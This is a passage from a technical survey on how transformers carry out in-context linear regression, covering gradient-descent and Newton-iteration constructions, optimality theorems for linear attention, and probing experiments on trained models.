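Transformer layers can also carry out gradient descent for problems other than ridge regression. For Lasso, the feed-forward layers pull each entry of w towards zero after the gradient step. The number of layers grows with 1/ε instead of log(1/ε), so halving the permitted excess in the Lasso loss roughly doubles the depth. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient descent to estimating functions that are assumed only to be smooth. Its network weights the examples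 by how close they are to x_q, forms polynomial terms from the inputs, and fits the polynomial in a number of gradient steps proportional to log n. The network needs only about log n parameters for its error to fall at the best possible rate as n grows, whereas earlier constructions needed a number that grows as a power of n.

### Choosing among algorithms

A single network can also choose a method to suit the prompt. For example, the right ridge penalty is unknown when the noise variance is unknown. *Transformers as Statisticians* constructs a network that splits the examples in the prompt into two groups, runs K ridge regressions with different penalties on the first group, and measures their errors on the second. Three more layers output an average of the predictors whose errors are nearly the lowest. The K regressions run in parallel in separate heads, so more candidates make the network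 wider but not deeper.

When the noise takes one of K known levels, the Bayes-optimal predictor is a weighted average of K ridge predictors, with weights that depend on the examples in a complicated way. The network checks predictions against held-out examples instead of computing these weights, and the average squared distance between its predictions and the Bayes-optimal ones is still at most of order (log K / n)^(1/3). So a network can closely match a Bayes-optimal predictor without doing anything that resembles Bayes' rule. However, the bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes eight times as many examples.

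In another construction, one attention layer with six heads checks whether every y value is 0 or 1. The network then runs logistic regression if so and least squares otherwise.

### Computing the inverse

The ridge formula (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy contains a matrix inverse, and several constructions compute it instead of descending a slope. Akyürek and colleagues use the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse when one more example arrives:

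(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x),

for a symmetric A. The only division is by a single number. In the running example with σ² = 0.25, the inverse starts at 1/0.25 = 4. The example with x = 1 changes it to 4 − 16/5 = 0.8, and the example with x = 2 changes it to 0.8 − 2.56/4.2 = 0.19. Multiplying by the sum of xy at each stage gives 0.96 and then 0.914, the exact ridge estimates after one and two examples.

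This exactness is attractive for a model that must predict after every example, but each update takes a constant number of layers, so n examples again take about n times as many. The token also has to carry the whole d × d matrix. For d = 20 that is 400 entries, or 210 without the duplicates, and the vectors in Garg and colleagues' model have only 256 entries for all the information they carry.

Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. It starts from a rough guess Z for the inverse of A and repeats

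Z ← 2Z − ZAZ.

Each step of Newton's iteration squares the relative error. In the running example without a penalty, A = 5, and the successive guesses for 1/A = 0.2 are Z = 0.1, 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. The corresponding estimates of w are 0.48, 0.72, 0.90 and 0.956. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 gives the same four estimates after one, two, four and eight steps, because it only halves the error at each step.

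Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, showed that linear attention is well suited to this calculation. It multiplies three quantities computed from the tokens (values, keys and queries), which matches the three-matrix product ZAZ. One layer with two heads is enough for a Newton step when A is symmetric, as XᵀX is, and two layers are enough for any square matrix. The full least-squares prediction with T Newton steps takes T + 3 layers, with one of the extra layers forming XᵀX and the other two combining the inverse with x_q and the outputs. Replacing XᵀX with XᵀX + σ²I gives ridge regression.

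The number of steps grows with log κ for Newton's iteration and with κ for gradient descent. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 10 Newton steps and 700 gradient descent steps for κ = 100 and an error of 0.001. Newton's iteration needs more memory because the network must store XᵀX and the current guess. Giannou and colleagues spread the rows of these matrices over the tokens, which keeps each token at 4d + 3 entries. Their layout gives the first d tokens identifying labels, so the prompt must have at least d tokens. It also lets every token attend to every other token.

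A network built only from linear attention can approximate ridge regression over a limited range of prompts, but it can't compute it exactly for all of them. Such a network only adds and multiplies, so its prediction is a polynomial in the entries of the prompt. Ridge regression can require dividing by a term such as x² + 0.25, and no polynomial equals 1/(x² + 0.25) for every x. Giannou and colleagues calculate that, given A as input, one layer can reach powers up to A³ and two layers up to A⁹. That is enough for two Newton steps, which reach A⁷, but not for two steps of a faster variant, which reach A¹⁷.

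Exact division requires another component. Standard transformers include layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues use it for their division operation, and Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, builds a complete least-squares fit around it. The problem has one input and an intercept, and the least-squares prediction is

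ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the examples, V is the variance of the inputs and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs. The network has two layers, two heads and only four entries per token. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second computes V and C and divides by V.

For the two running examples, V = 0.25 and C = 0.15. With x_q = 1, the second attention layer writes a vector to the token for x_q that looks like this, using a scale factor of 0.001:

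(0.25, −0.000053, 0.000053, −0.25).

The middle entries are 0.001 × C(x_q − x̄)/√2, with opposite signs. They are so small that the standard deviation depends almost entirely on the outer entries and is about V/√2, or 0.177. Dividing by it turns the second entry into −0.0003, and multiplying by 1,000 to undo the scale factor gives −0.3, which is (C/V)(x_q − x̄). Adding ȳ = 1.5 gives 1.2, which is correct because the fitted line has an intercept and so runs through both points.

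In this version, the averages wrongly include the token for x_q. With two examples, the network would use 2.0 instead of 1.5 for x̄, so the construction works only for long prompts. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) removes the problem by masking that token. Both versions need a very small scale factor, and Hagiwara notes that this forces the weights to be either close to zero or extremely large. Such weights seem hard to reach through ordinary training. Hagiwara does report a trained network that uses the masked construction, but it was trained with a penalty that favours zero weights and with the least-squares answer itself as the target.

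The table gives the cost of the main constructions. "Proportional to" leaves out constant factors that the proofs don't always state.

| Method | Layers | Width and heads | Architecture | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k gradient steps on all examples | k | d + 1 entries, 1 head | linear attention, x_q masked | von Oswald and colleagues |
| One gradient step on one example | constant | proportional to d | softmax decoder | Akyürek and colleagues |
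| Ridge update for one example | constant | proportional to d² | softmax decoder | Akyürek and colleagues |
| Ridge regression to error ε | 2κ ln(B/ε) + 1 | proportional to d, up to 3 heads | ReLU attention | *Transformers as Statisticians* |
| Ridge with a choice of K penalties | proportional to ln(1/ε) | heads proportional to K | ReLU attention | *Transformers as Statisticians* |
| Least squares with T Newton steps | T + 3 | 4d + 3 entries, 2 heads | linear attention, no mask | Giannou and colleagues |
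| Least-squares line, one input and intercept | 2 | 4 entries, 2 heads | linear attention, layer normalization, x_q masked | Hagiwara |

### What a construction proves

A construction proves that an architecture of a given size can compute a function. The best network of that size must therefore have a loss at least as low as the one built by hand. *Transformers as Statisticians* uses this to prove that, among networks of a fixed size with bounded weights, the one with the lowest loss on enough training prompts predicts new linear-regression prompts almost as well as the best linear predictor for each task. But the theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss. Ching and colleagues, who prove a similar result, note that finding it is usually intractable, and they leave the behaviour of training as a separate problem.

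The network size given in a construction is only an upper bound on the size needed. An earlier construction of Newton's iteration used thirteen layers for each step, while Giannou and colleagues need one or two for the same calculation. A 12-layer network might therefore compute ridge regression accurately even where the formula in *Transformers as Statisticians* gives 126 layers. Some bounds are too large to have much bearing on real models. Giannou and colleagues also construct a network that runs Newton's method for logistic regression, and its width grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the error, so an error of 0.1 would mean a factor of a hundred million.

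A construction also does not show that training finds those weights. Von Oswald and colleagues make this point about Akyürek and colleagues' network, and Akyürek and colleagues describe their own results as bounds on what it takes to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

A network with exactly the right outputs could still use a different construction. For example, two steps of Newton's iteration, started from η times the identity matrix, give the same prediction as four gradient steps of size η on every prompt. Gradient descent also has at least two implementations. In the *Transformers as Statisticians* network, each token holds an estimate of w. In von Oswald and colleagues' network, the tokens hold residuals, and for d > 1 no single token contains w. A researcher who searched the activations for w could therefore find it in one network and miss it in the other.

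In a linear attention layer, doubling the values and halving the keys leaves the output unchanged, so a trained layer can have different weights from the construction and still compute the same thing. Von Oswald and colleagues' layer is small enough that they could correct for this and compare the two directly, and they report a match for trained networks with linear attention.

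## Which solution does training find in a transformer with linear attention?

A single layer of linear attention trained on regression tasks with normal inputs and a normal prior learns one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Theorems establish this for the trained layer, whereas the constructions in the previous section only show what weights could do. The trained layer predicts as well as any single layer of linear attention can, but its error is usually far above that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. The proofs cover much less for models with several layers.

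### The best single layer

The tokens and mask are the same as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, so the examples affect the layer's output only through the sums Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, Σ yᵢxᵢ and Σ yᵢ². For any setting of its weights, the layer is a linear predictor whose weight vector is some combination of these sums.

A symmetry argument eliminates two of the three. Flip the signs of w and of all the noise terms. Every y then changes sign, the new prompt is exactly as probable as the old one, and the right answer changes sign too. Only Σ yᵢxᵢ changes sign with it. Any weight on the other two sums shifts the estimate the same way for both prompts, which adds error on average. The best layer therefore estimates w as

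ŵ = B Σ yᵢxᵢ = BXᵀy,

where B is a fixed d × d matrix. In a plain gradient step, B would be η times the identity matrix, and allowing any fixed matrix is what makes the step preconditioned. Training has only B left to choose, and choosing it is itself a regression problem, that of predicting w from Xᵀy across all the training tasks.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, solved this problem for noisy outputs, with the inputs and w both drawn from N(0, I). No direction is special in that case, so B is a multiple of the identity. They proved that every setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss predicts η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q), and their expression for the step size works out to

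η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²).

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, treated noise-free outputs and inputs from N(0, Λ), where the covariance matrix Λ allows some directions to vary more than others. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, the optimal step size is

1/((n + 1)λ + T),

where T is the sum of the variances over all d directions. Suppose d = 2 and the variances are 1 and 0.1. With ten examples, the step sizes are 0.083 and 0.455, a ratio of 5.5. With a hundred examples the ratio is 9.1, close to the ratio of 10 that multiplying by the inverse of Λ would give. The term T holds back the step along low-variance directions when there are few examples to estimate them from, and Ahn and colleagues compare it to a regularizer.

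Both results describe the lowest point of the loss. Training might not reach it, because the output depends on products of trained matrices, which makes the loss non-convex. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that an idealized form of training reaches this minimum.

| Source | Inputs | Prior on w | Noise | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
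| Ahn and colleagues | N(0, Λ) | N(0, I) | none | one formula for the optimal weights |
| Mahankali and colleagues | N(0, I), or N(0, Λ) | N(0, I), or N(0, Λ⁻¹) | σ² | all optimal weights |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | N(0, Λ) | N(0, I) | none | the end point of training |

All three cover the case σ² = 0 and Λ = I, and there each gives a step size of 1/(n + d + 1).

### How far the best step is from the Bayes-optimal predictor

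Take d = 1, n = 2 and σ² = 0.25. Write S for the sum of x² over the two examples. S averages 2 and S² averages 8. The layer's estimate is η Σ xᵢyᵢ, which equals ηSw plus noise, so its expected squared error is

1 − 2η·2 + η²(8 + 0.25·2) = 1 − 4η + 8.5η².

The error reaches its minimum of 0.53 at η = 4/17 ≈ 0.235. The Bayes-optimal ridge predictor has an expected error of about 0.23 on the same prompts, and always guessing w = 0 has an error of 1.

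The layer does badly because its step size is fixed. Ridge regression divides by S + 0.25, a number that it computes from the prompt. The layer divides by 4.25 whatever the prompt contains. The table gives the share of the true w that each method recovers, leaving aside the noise:

| Sum of x² in the prompt | Best single step | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
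| 10 | 2.35 | 0.98 |

For the running example, (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), the layer's estimate is 4.8/4.25 = 1.13, against 0.914 for ridge. When S exceeds 8.5, which happens in about one prompt in 70, the step overshoots so far that guessing zero would usually be more accurate. A step size of 0.5 would be right for the average S, but it would cause too much error on the rare prompts with large S.

When the inputs and w are drawn from N(0, I) in d dimensions, the single layer's error divided by d is (d + 1 + σ²)/(n + d + 1 + σ²), where n is the number of examples. With d = 20, no noise and 40 examples, this is 21/61, or about 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for Garg and colleagues' transformer. The single layer would need about 2,080 examples to reach 0.01.

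But the gap nearly disappears when the noise is large. If σ² is 25 instead of 0.25 in the small example, the layer's error is 0.931 and ridge's is 0.930. The ridge formula inverts XᵀX + σ²I, and when σ² is much larger than the entries of XᵀX, this matrix is nearly the same for every prompt, so a fixed step size is enough. Claims that one gradient step is "nearly Bayes-optimal" depend on conditions such as large noise.

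Training on squared error moves this layer towards the ridge predictor, as it would any network. The layer learns a single step of gradient descent instead because that is the closest it can get to ridge regression, as Mahankali and colleagues proved.

### Training reaches the optimum

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over infinitely many prompts. In one dimension the argument is short. The layer multiplies two trained numbers, a from the value matrix and b from the keys and queries, and only the product ab affects its predictions. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 and the layer divides its sum by n. Up to a constant factor, the flow is then

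da/dt = b(1 − Γab), db/dt = a(1 − Γab), with Γ = 1 + 2/n.

If a and b start equal and positive, they stay equal. Their product ab rises when it is below 1/Γ and falls when it is above, so it settles at 1/Γ. For n = 2 this is 0.5, and dividing by n gives a step size of 0.25, the noise-free optimum. If a and b both start at 0, training never changes them, so the problem is not convex.

The proof in d dimensions needs a similar initialization. The value matrix starts with a single non-zero entry, the one that multiplies y. The key-query matrix starts as a random matrix with a special symmetric form and the same magnitude, and the scale shared by the two matrices must be below a stated limit. The theorem doesn't cover the usual random initialization, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave other starting points to future work.

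They also calculated how the trained layer behaves on new prompts. Its error is the sum of a term proportional to 1/n′, where n′ is the number of examples in the test prompt, and a term proportional to 1/n², where n is the number in each training prompt. Adding examples at test time reduces only the first term. For instance, a layer trained on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions keeps the shrinkage that suited 40 examples, so its estimate approaches 0.66w, not w, as the test prompt grows.

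Because the preconditioner is stored in the weights, it is right only for the covariance of the training inputs. If every input in a test prompt is c times as large, yᵢ and xᵢ in each example both grow by a factor of c, which makes the prediction c² times too large. Least squares would not have this error. If only the tasks change, a layer given a long prompt still comes close to the best linear predictor for any w, even when the outputs are noisy or not linear in x.

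Training on varied covariances doesn't fix this. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew the variance λ of each input coordinate separately for each prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow again reaches the global optimum. For very long prompts, the preconditioner it finds is the average of λ² divided by the average of λ³, which is 2/6 = 1/3. The prediction is correct for a prompt with λ = 3 but only a third of the correct size for a prompt with λ = 1.

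Larger transformers are less sensitive to changes in covariance, but still fail when the change is large. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional data. Those trained with the identity covariance did well on random covariances of ordinary size, but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances helped, though these models still didn't match least squares at nine times the variance.

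### A prior with a non-zero mean

The symmetry argument above holds only if the prior is centred on zero. Tasks often have something in common, and a natural way to represent this is to draw w from a normal distribution with mean β.

One layer of linear attention handles this badly. Everything in its output is a sum over examples that grows with the size of their inputs, so it can't simply output β·x_q. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, proved a lower bound on the resulting loss. With inputs from N(0, I), the best attention layer has an error that exceeds the best achievable with an added feed-forward layer by at least

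2|β|²/(3(n + 1)).

In the small example with a prior mean of 10, the excess is at least 22. With the feed-forward layer, the error stays at 0.53 regardless of the prior mean.

The feed-forward layer in this block omits the usual non-linear function and adds β·x_q to the prediction. The value matrix can then supply yᵢ − β·xᵢ in place of yᵢ, so the block computes one gradient step that starts from β instead of zero. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett proved that every optimal block is in effect an estimator of this kind, and that gradient flow on such estimators finds the best one. They also proved that this best estimator comes close to the Bayes-optimal error when the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, which is the condition that made the single step accurate at σ² = 25.

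Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent*, looked for the same result without a feed-forward layer. They used several attention heads and put an initial guess of the answer into the token for x_q, where the usual set-up has a zero. They proved an upper bound on the number of heads this problem needs, but in their experiments multi-head attention still did worse than a single gradient step. They therefore proposed a single-head layer with a trainable initial guess. An ordinary linear attention layer can only start from zero, so it matches gradient descent only when the prior is centred on zero.

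### Several layers

A second gradient step helps less than one might expect when both step sizes are fixed, because each size is still a compromise between prompts with small inputs and prompts with large inputs. In the small example, the lowest error is 0.43 with two steps of the same size and 0.39 with two steps of different sizes, compared with 0.23 for ridge regression.

The theory is also weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that for two layers and inputs from N(0, I), gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate is optimal, but only among networks whose weights have a restricted form. For any number of layers, with w drawn from N(0, Λ⁻¹), they proved that the loss has critical points at which each layer takes a gradient step with a preconditioner proportional to Λ⁻¹. A critical point is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, though strictly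 their proof gives gradients arbitrarily close to zero. It need not be a minimum, and they show that the loss can have more than one.

Experiments by Ahn and colleagues suggest that training reaches that solution. They trained three-layer networks with d = 5 and 20 examples, in five runs with different covariances. The loss fell almost to zero. The learned matrices approached multiples of Λ⁻¹ and came no closer to the identity, so the networks did not run plain gradient descent. When they let the layers transform the inputs too, the networks also learned the curvature correction that von Oswald and colleagues had found, with larger steps in later layers.

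Looped transformers apply the same layer repeatedly, so they have only one set of weights and are easier to analyse. Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* that the optimal looped linear transformer performs several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse covariance, and that gradient flow converges.

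Their bound on the loss, however, was worse than what a single gradient step achieves, whatever the dimension d, prompt length or number of loops. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points this out and improves the bound, showing that the loop has a lower loss than the single layer from two passes on, and that a number of passes proportional to log d is enough to make the loss very small. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) addresses a separate concern, that multi-step descent may need exponentially many examples. For a closely related task, its error bound after T steps shrinks as exp(−T/(2κ)), where κ measures how much the curvature of the loss on the prompt's examples varies with direction. That factor is about 0.007 after twenty steps with κ = 2. The bound requires only that the examples be well-conditioned, meaning that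 κ is small.

### Softmax attention and classification

For very long prompts, softmax makes little difference. Suppose the inputs come from N(0, 1), the outputs are y = wx, and example i has score qxᵢ for a query q. Softmax weights each example in proportion to exp(qxᵢ). Multiplying the density of N(0, 1) by exp(qx) and normalizing gives the density of N(q, 1), so the weighted average of y tends to wq as the number of examples n grows. Linear attention divided by n has the same limit.

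*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses the correspondence between softmax and linear attention on long prompts to extend the convergence result for linear attention to softmax. It proves that gradient flow reaches the Bayes-optimal error in the limit of infinitely long prompts. That error is easy to reach in this limit, because unlimited examples determine w completely and even a single step of gradient descent on them can recover it.

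Softmax attention has an advantage over linear attention in classification. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, gave one-layer models points on a sphere, each labelled by the nearest of several hidden class vectors, and asked for the class of a new point. Linear attention can take one gradient step on the classification loss. Softmax attention can do the same in a richer space where nearby points count most, with a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the new point. They compared the loss, the entropy and the probability of the right class between trained models and these constructions on each prompt, and concluded that both kinds of attention use the constructions. The softmax models did better on harder versions of the task.

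Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a case where softmax attention implements an algorithm exactly. With labels yᵢ = ±1 and zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, their loss is Σ exp(−zᵢ·w), which they treat as a form of logistic regression. Its negative gradient is Σ zᵢ exp(−zᵢ·w). Dividing this by the loss gives an average of the zᵢ with softmax weights, for scores −zᵢ·w. One softmax layer with w stored in the last token computes this average, and adding it to w is a step of normalized gradient descent.

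Zhang and Cao trained one such layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent and then applied it repeatedly. They proved that training converges and that the looped model approaches the direction of the boundary that separates the classes with the widest margin. However, the trained layer takes normalized steps instead of the ordinary ones it was trained to imitate.

### How much follows from the architecture

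That last result supports an objection to this whole line of work. If a softmax layer learns normalized gradient descent from a teacher that doesn't use it, the result may show what the layer can compute but little about which solutions training favors. The objection is even stronger for linear attention, because the layer's estimate is always a combination of three sums, symmetry removes two of them, and any fixed matrix times the third counts as a step of preconditioned gradient descent.

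Mahankali and colleagues give the clearest evidence for the objection. They replaced the linear tasks with non-linear ones, such as neural networks of any depth with random weights. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, which is a poor method for such data. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the outputs.

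Calling this solution gradient descent is also generous. The estimate η Σ yᵢxᵢ is the first step of gradient descent from zero, but it is equally a scaled average of the products yᵢxᵢ, an old and crude estimator that Garg and colleagues used as a baseline. Similarly, Dragutinović and colleagues' softmax layer could be described as averaging the labels of nearby examples. Gradient descent differs from a one-off average by correcting its own errors in later steps, so a single step isn't enough to distinguish the two.

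Training sets the step size according to n, d and σ² and adapts the preconditioner to the covariance of the inputs. The architecture doesn't fix these values, so the proofs that training finds them are results about learning. But they only show which step the layer takes, given that it takes one.

A deeper network could in principle learn another kind of algorithm, but the three-layer networks could not in the version where each layer learned only a preconditioner. Ahn and colleagues had fixed all the other weights in advance, and they prove that every network of that form runs preconditioned gradient descent. The version with transformed inputs left more room, and the trained networks departed from ordinary gradient descent.

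## What algorithm do deeper trained transformers run?

Trained transformers with several layers refine their prediction from layer to layer, much faster than plain gradient descent would. Nobody has narrowed the computation down to one named algorithm. Since no theorem shows which solution training finds in these models, researchers compare a trained network with candidate algorithms by looking at its predictions, its weights, or quantities read out of its layers.

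### Matching one trained layer to gradient descent

The simplest and most complete comparison comes from von Oswald and colleagues, who trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten noise-free examples in ten dimensions, with each entry of x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Their control was the same layer with hand-set weights that perform one gradient step, with the step size chosen by a search over 10,000 tasks.

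On another 10,000 tasks, they compared the two layers' predictions and the weight vectors implied by those predictions. Like Garg and colleagues, they obtained the weight vectors by differentiating each prediction with respect to the new x. The predictions were almost the same, and the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors was close to 1.

Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the hand-set ones. A layer's behaviour depends only on two matrix products, one from the keys and queries and one from the values and output projection, and scaling one up while scaling the other down by the same factor leaves it unchanged. To correct for this, they divided the first product by the average of its diagonal entries and multiplied the second by the same number. The trained matrices then looked like the hand-set ones. A layer whose weights were the average of the two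 sets also had the same loss as either, which would be unlikely if the weights encoded different solutions.

Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both the layer and the gradient-descent control soon diverged, because a step size tuned for a single use is too large to repeat. When they scaled both updates by 0.75, both losses fell in the same way over 50 repetitions. This is good evidence that the layer contains a reusable update, which a comparison of single predictions couldn't show.

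### Several layers and GD++

Plain gradient descent stops matching trained transformers once they have a second layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network whose layers share weights. It had a lower loss than two gradient steps with a tuned step size, and its implied weight vectors diverged from those of gradient descent as training went on.

A variant called GD++ fits much better. It combines each gradient step with the curvature correction described earlier, replacing the inputs x with (I − γXᵀX)x. With its one extra parameter, γ, and the step size tuned, GD++ matched the two-layer network almost perfectly. The weights also matched after the same rescaling. A one-layer network doesn't show the correction because the transformed inputs matter only to later layers.

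The benefit of GD++ grows quickly with depth. Take a direction in which XᵀX has the eigenvalue λ. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηλ, so after five steps the error is a polynomial of degree 5 in λ. In GD++, each layer also changes the eigenvalue for the next layer, from λ to

λ(1 − γλ)².

The degree of this expression in the original λ triples with every layer, so the error after five layers is a polynomial of degree 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. A higher degree lets the network shrink the error in steep and flat directions at the same time, so GD++ behaves more like a second-order method than plain gradient descent does.

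Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a five-layer network in which each layer had its own weights. Its loss was close to zero, and GD++ again matched its predictions almost perfectly, this time with a separate step size and γ for each layer. The simple rescaling matched the trained weights to the hand-set ones in only some training runs. In the others, averaging the two sets of weights raised the loss. They think this happened because rescaling one layer affects the next, and they left finding a better correction to later work.

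GD++ was found after the first description failed, and its adjustable numbers make a good fit easier. The five-layer match is also less tight on inputs far from the training range. However, ten adjustable numbers are few compared with the 1,210 matrix entries they describe. With tokens of 11 entries and one head per layer, each of the five layers has two matrix products with 121 entries each. A fair reading is that GD++ is a good summary of what these networks compute on ordinary prompts, but that for separate layers nobody has shown that the weights carry it out.

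The evidence for gradient descent gets weaker as the networks get closer to standard transformers. A 12-layer network with linear attention, four heads per layer and feed-forward layers closely resembled 12 steps of GD++. With softmax attention and layer normalization, von Oswald and colleagues needed small changes to the architecture, and the alignment with gradient descent was worse than for linear attention. This partial match is not enough to support their conclusion that gradient-based learning can explain in-context learning in standard transformers.

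They also tested networks that receive x and y as separate tokens. A two-layer network with softmax in its first layer learned to match one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each x token became sensitive to the y token that follows it but not to the others. This suggests that the first layer copies each y into its x token and the second takes the gradient step. They couldn't train the network with linear attention alone.

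### Ordinary transformers of different depths

Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers and compared their predictions with those of known methods to find the closest match. Their main model had 16 layers, four heads and a hidden size of 512. On noise-free prompts with d = 8, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 per dimension at almost every prompt length. With fewer than eight examples, its predictions agreed with those of the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

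They then added noise and varied both the noise variance σ² and the prior variance τ². In every case, the ridge penalty that best described the model's predictions was σ²/τ², the Bayes-optimal value. Like the comparisons in the second section, this result supports the Bayesian account of the outputs but doesn't show which algorithm produces them.

The results for smaller models are more informative about the algorithm. On noise-free prompts, Akyürek and colleagues found three regimes:

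| Layers | Closest reference predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | one gradient step, though the match is poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | least squares |

They call these changes algorithmic phase transitions, but the label depends on which reference predictors they compared the networks with. These included one gradient step on all the examples and one pass of gradient steps on single examples, but not several steps on all the examples. Ridge regression and a few gradient steps can be hard to tell apart. Suppose XᵀX has the eigenvalues 5 and 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 recovers 91 per cent of the least-squares solution in the direction with eigenvalue 5 and 67 per cent in the other. Four gradient steps of size 0.24 recover nearly 100 per cent and 67 per cent. A three-layer network that had not finished fitting the data might therefore look closest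 to ridge regression among these predictors. The outputs had no noise, so there was no statistical reason to shrink the estimate.

A similar experiment on the size of the token vectors counts against the hand-built construction that updates an inverse matrix. That construction needs space for d² entries in a token, which is 64 for d = 8 and 256 for d = 16. Trained models became ridge-like with 16 entries per token for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16. These small models must use a more compact method or spread the matrix over several tokens.

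Akyürek and colleagues also found that the 16-layer model's prediction is not quite a linear function of the new x for short prompts, and becomes more linear as examples accumulate. Gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all give exactly linear predictions, so none of them describes the model exactly on short prompts.

### Looking for the weight vector inside the network

To find out how the model reaches its answers, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on a model for d = 4. A probe is a small network that learns to predict some quantity from the activations of a frozen model. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity. They trained the probes to predict the moment vector Xᵀy, which gradient descent and ridge regression both use, and the least-squares weight vector.

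Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe took a weighted average of the layer's activations over all tokens and passed it to either a linear map or a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. The moment vector Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector w around layer 12, as one would expect if the model computes Xᵀy first and then solves for w. The probes read both quantities mostly from the latest y token, but once there were at least four examples, they weighted all the later y tokens evenly.

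Both quantities were much easier to decode with the two-layer probe than with the linear one, so the model doesn't store them in the plain form used by the hand-built constructions. But the two-layer result is hard to interpret. With d = 4, the weight vector w is a function of 14 numbers, the four entries of Xᵀy and the ten distinct entries of XᵀX. A probe with 512 hidden units could learn to approximate that function itself, in which case the layer would need to contain only those 14 numbers.

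As a control against trivial success, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on a single task in which every entry of w is 1, and probes on that model did much worse. But that model only has to add up the entries of each new x, so it doesn't need any information about the outputs y. The control shows that a probe can't recover w from activations that have discarded the examples, but not that the main model calculated w.

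The probes' failure at the input layer is not strong evidence either. Each probe averages over tokens before it applies any non-linear function. In the input, x and y are in separate tokens, so with several examples the average no longer shows which y belongs to which x. Such a probe would fail there even if it were powerful enough to solve the regression.

Even a perfect probe would show only that a quantity is present in the model. To show that the model uses the quantity, one would have to change it and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. Finding Xᵀy also does little to identify the algorithm, because gradient descent, Newton's iteration and direct inversion all use it. Akyürek and colleagues reasonably call this evidence preliminary.

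### The case for Newton's iteration

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu and colleagues compared the progress of whole layers with that of whole algorithms. Their candidate algorithm was Newton's iteration, which approximates the inverse of A = XᵀX by repeating Z ← 2Z − ZAZ, as described in the constructions section.

Newton's iteration has its largest advantage over gradient descent on badly scaled data, because gradient descent is slow to reduce the error in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, a gradient step of size one over the largest eigenvalue removes only 1 per cent of the error in that direction, so ten steps leave about 90 per cent of it. Newton's iteration squares the remaining fraction at each step, so ten steps leave 0.99^1,024, or about 0.003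 per cent.

Fu and colleagues read a prediction out of every layer of a trained transformer by fitting a separate linear map to each layer's activations. For each layer, they then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent gave the most similar errors. The best-matching number of Newton steps rose linearly with depth, by about three per middle layer, while the matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially. These findings are equivalent because T Newton steps give the same prediction as 2ᵀ gradient steps, so three more Newton steps correspond to eight times as many gradient steps. They also found that transformers do well on badly scaled inputs, where gradient descent does poorly.

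This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A 12-layer network would have to match thousands of gradient steps, and its layers lack the capacity to take them one by one. The evidence for Newton's iteration is weaker, because the comparison only measures how fast the error falls. Any method whose polynomial degree multiplies with each layer would also give a straight line against Newton steps. For example, five layers of GD++ produce a polynomial of degree 121, close to the 128 of seven Newton steps. The fitted linear maps add another uncertainty, since they may extract an answer from each layer in a way that the intact network never does.

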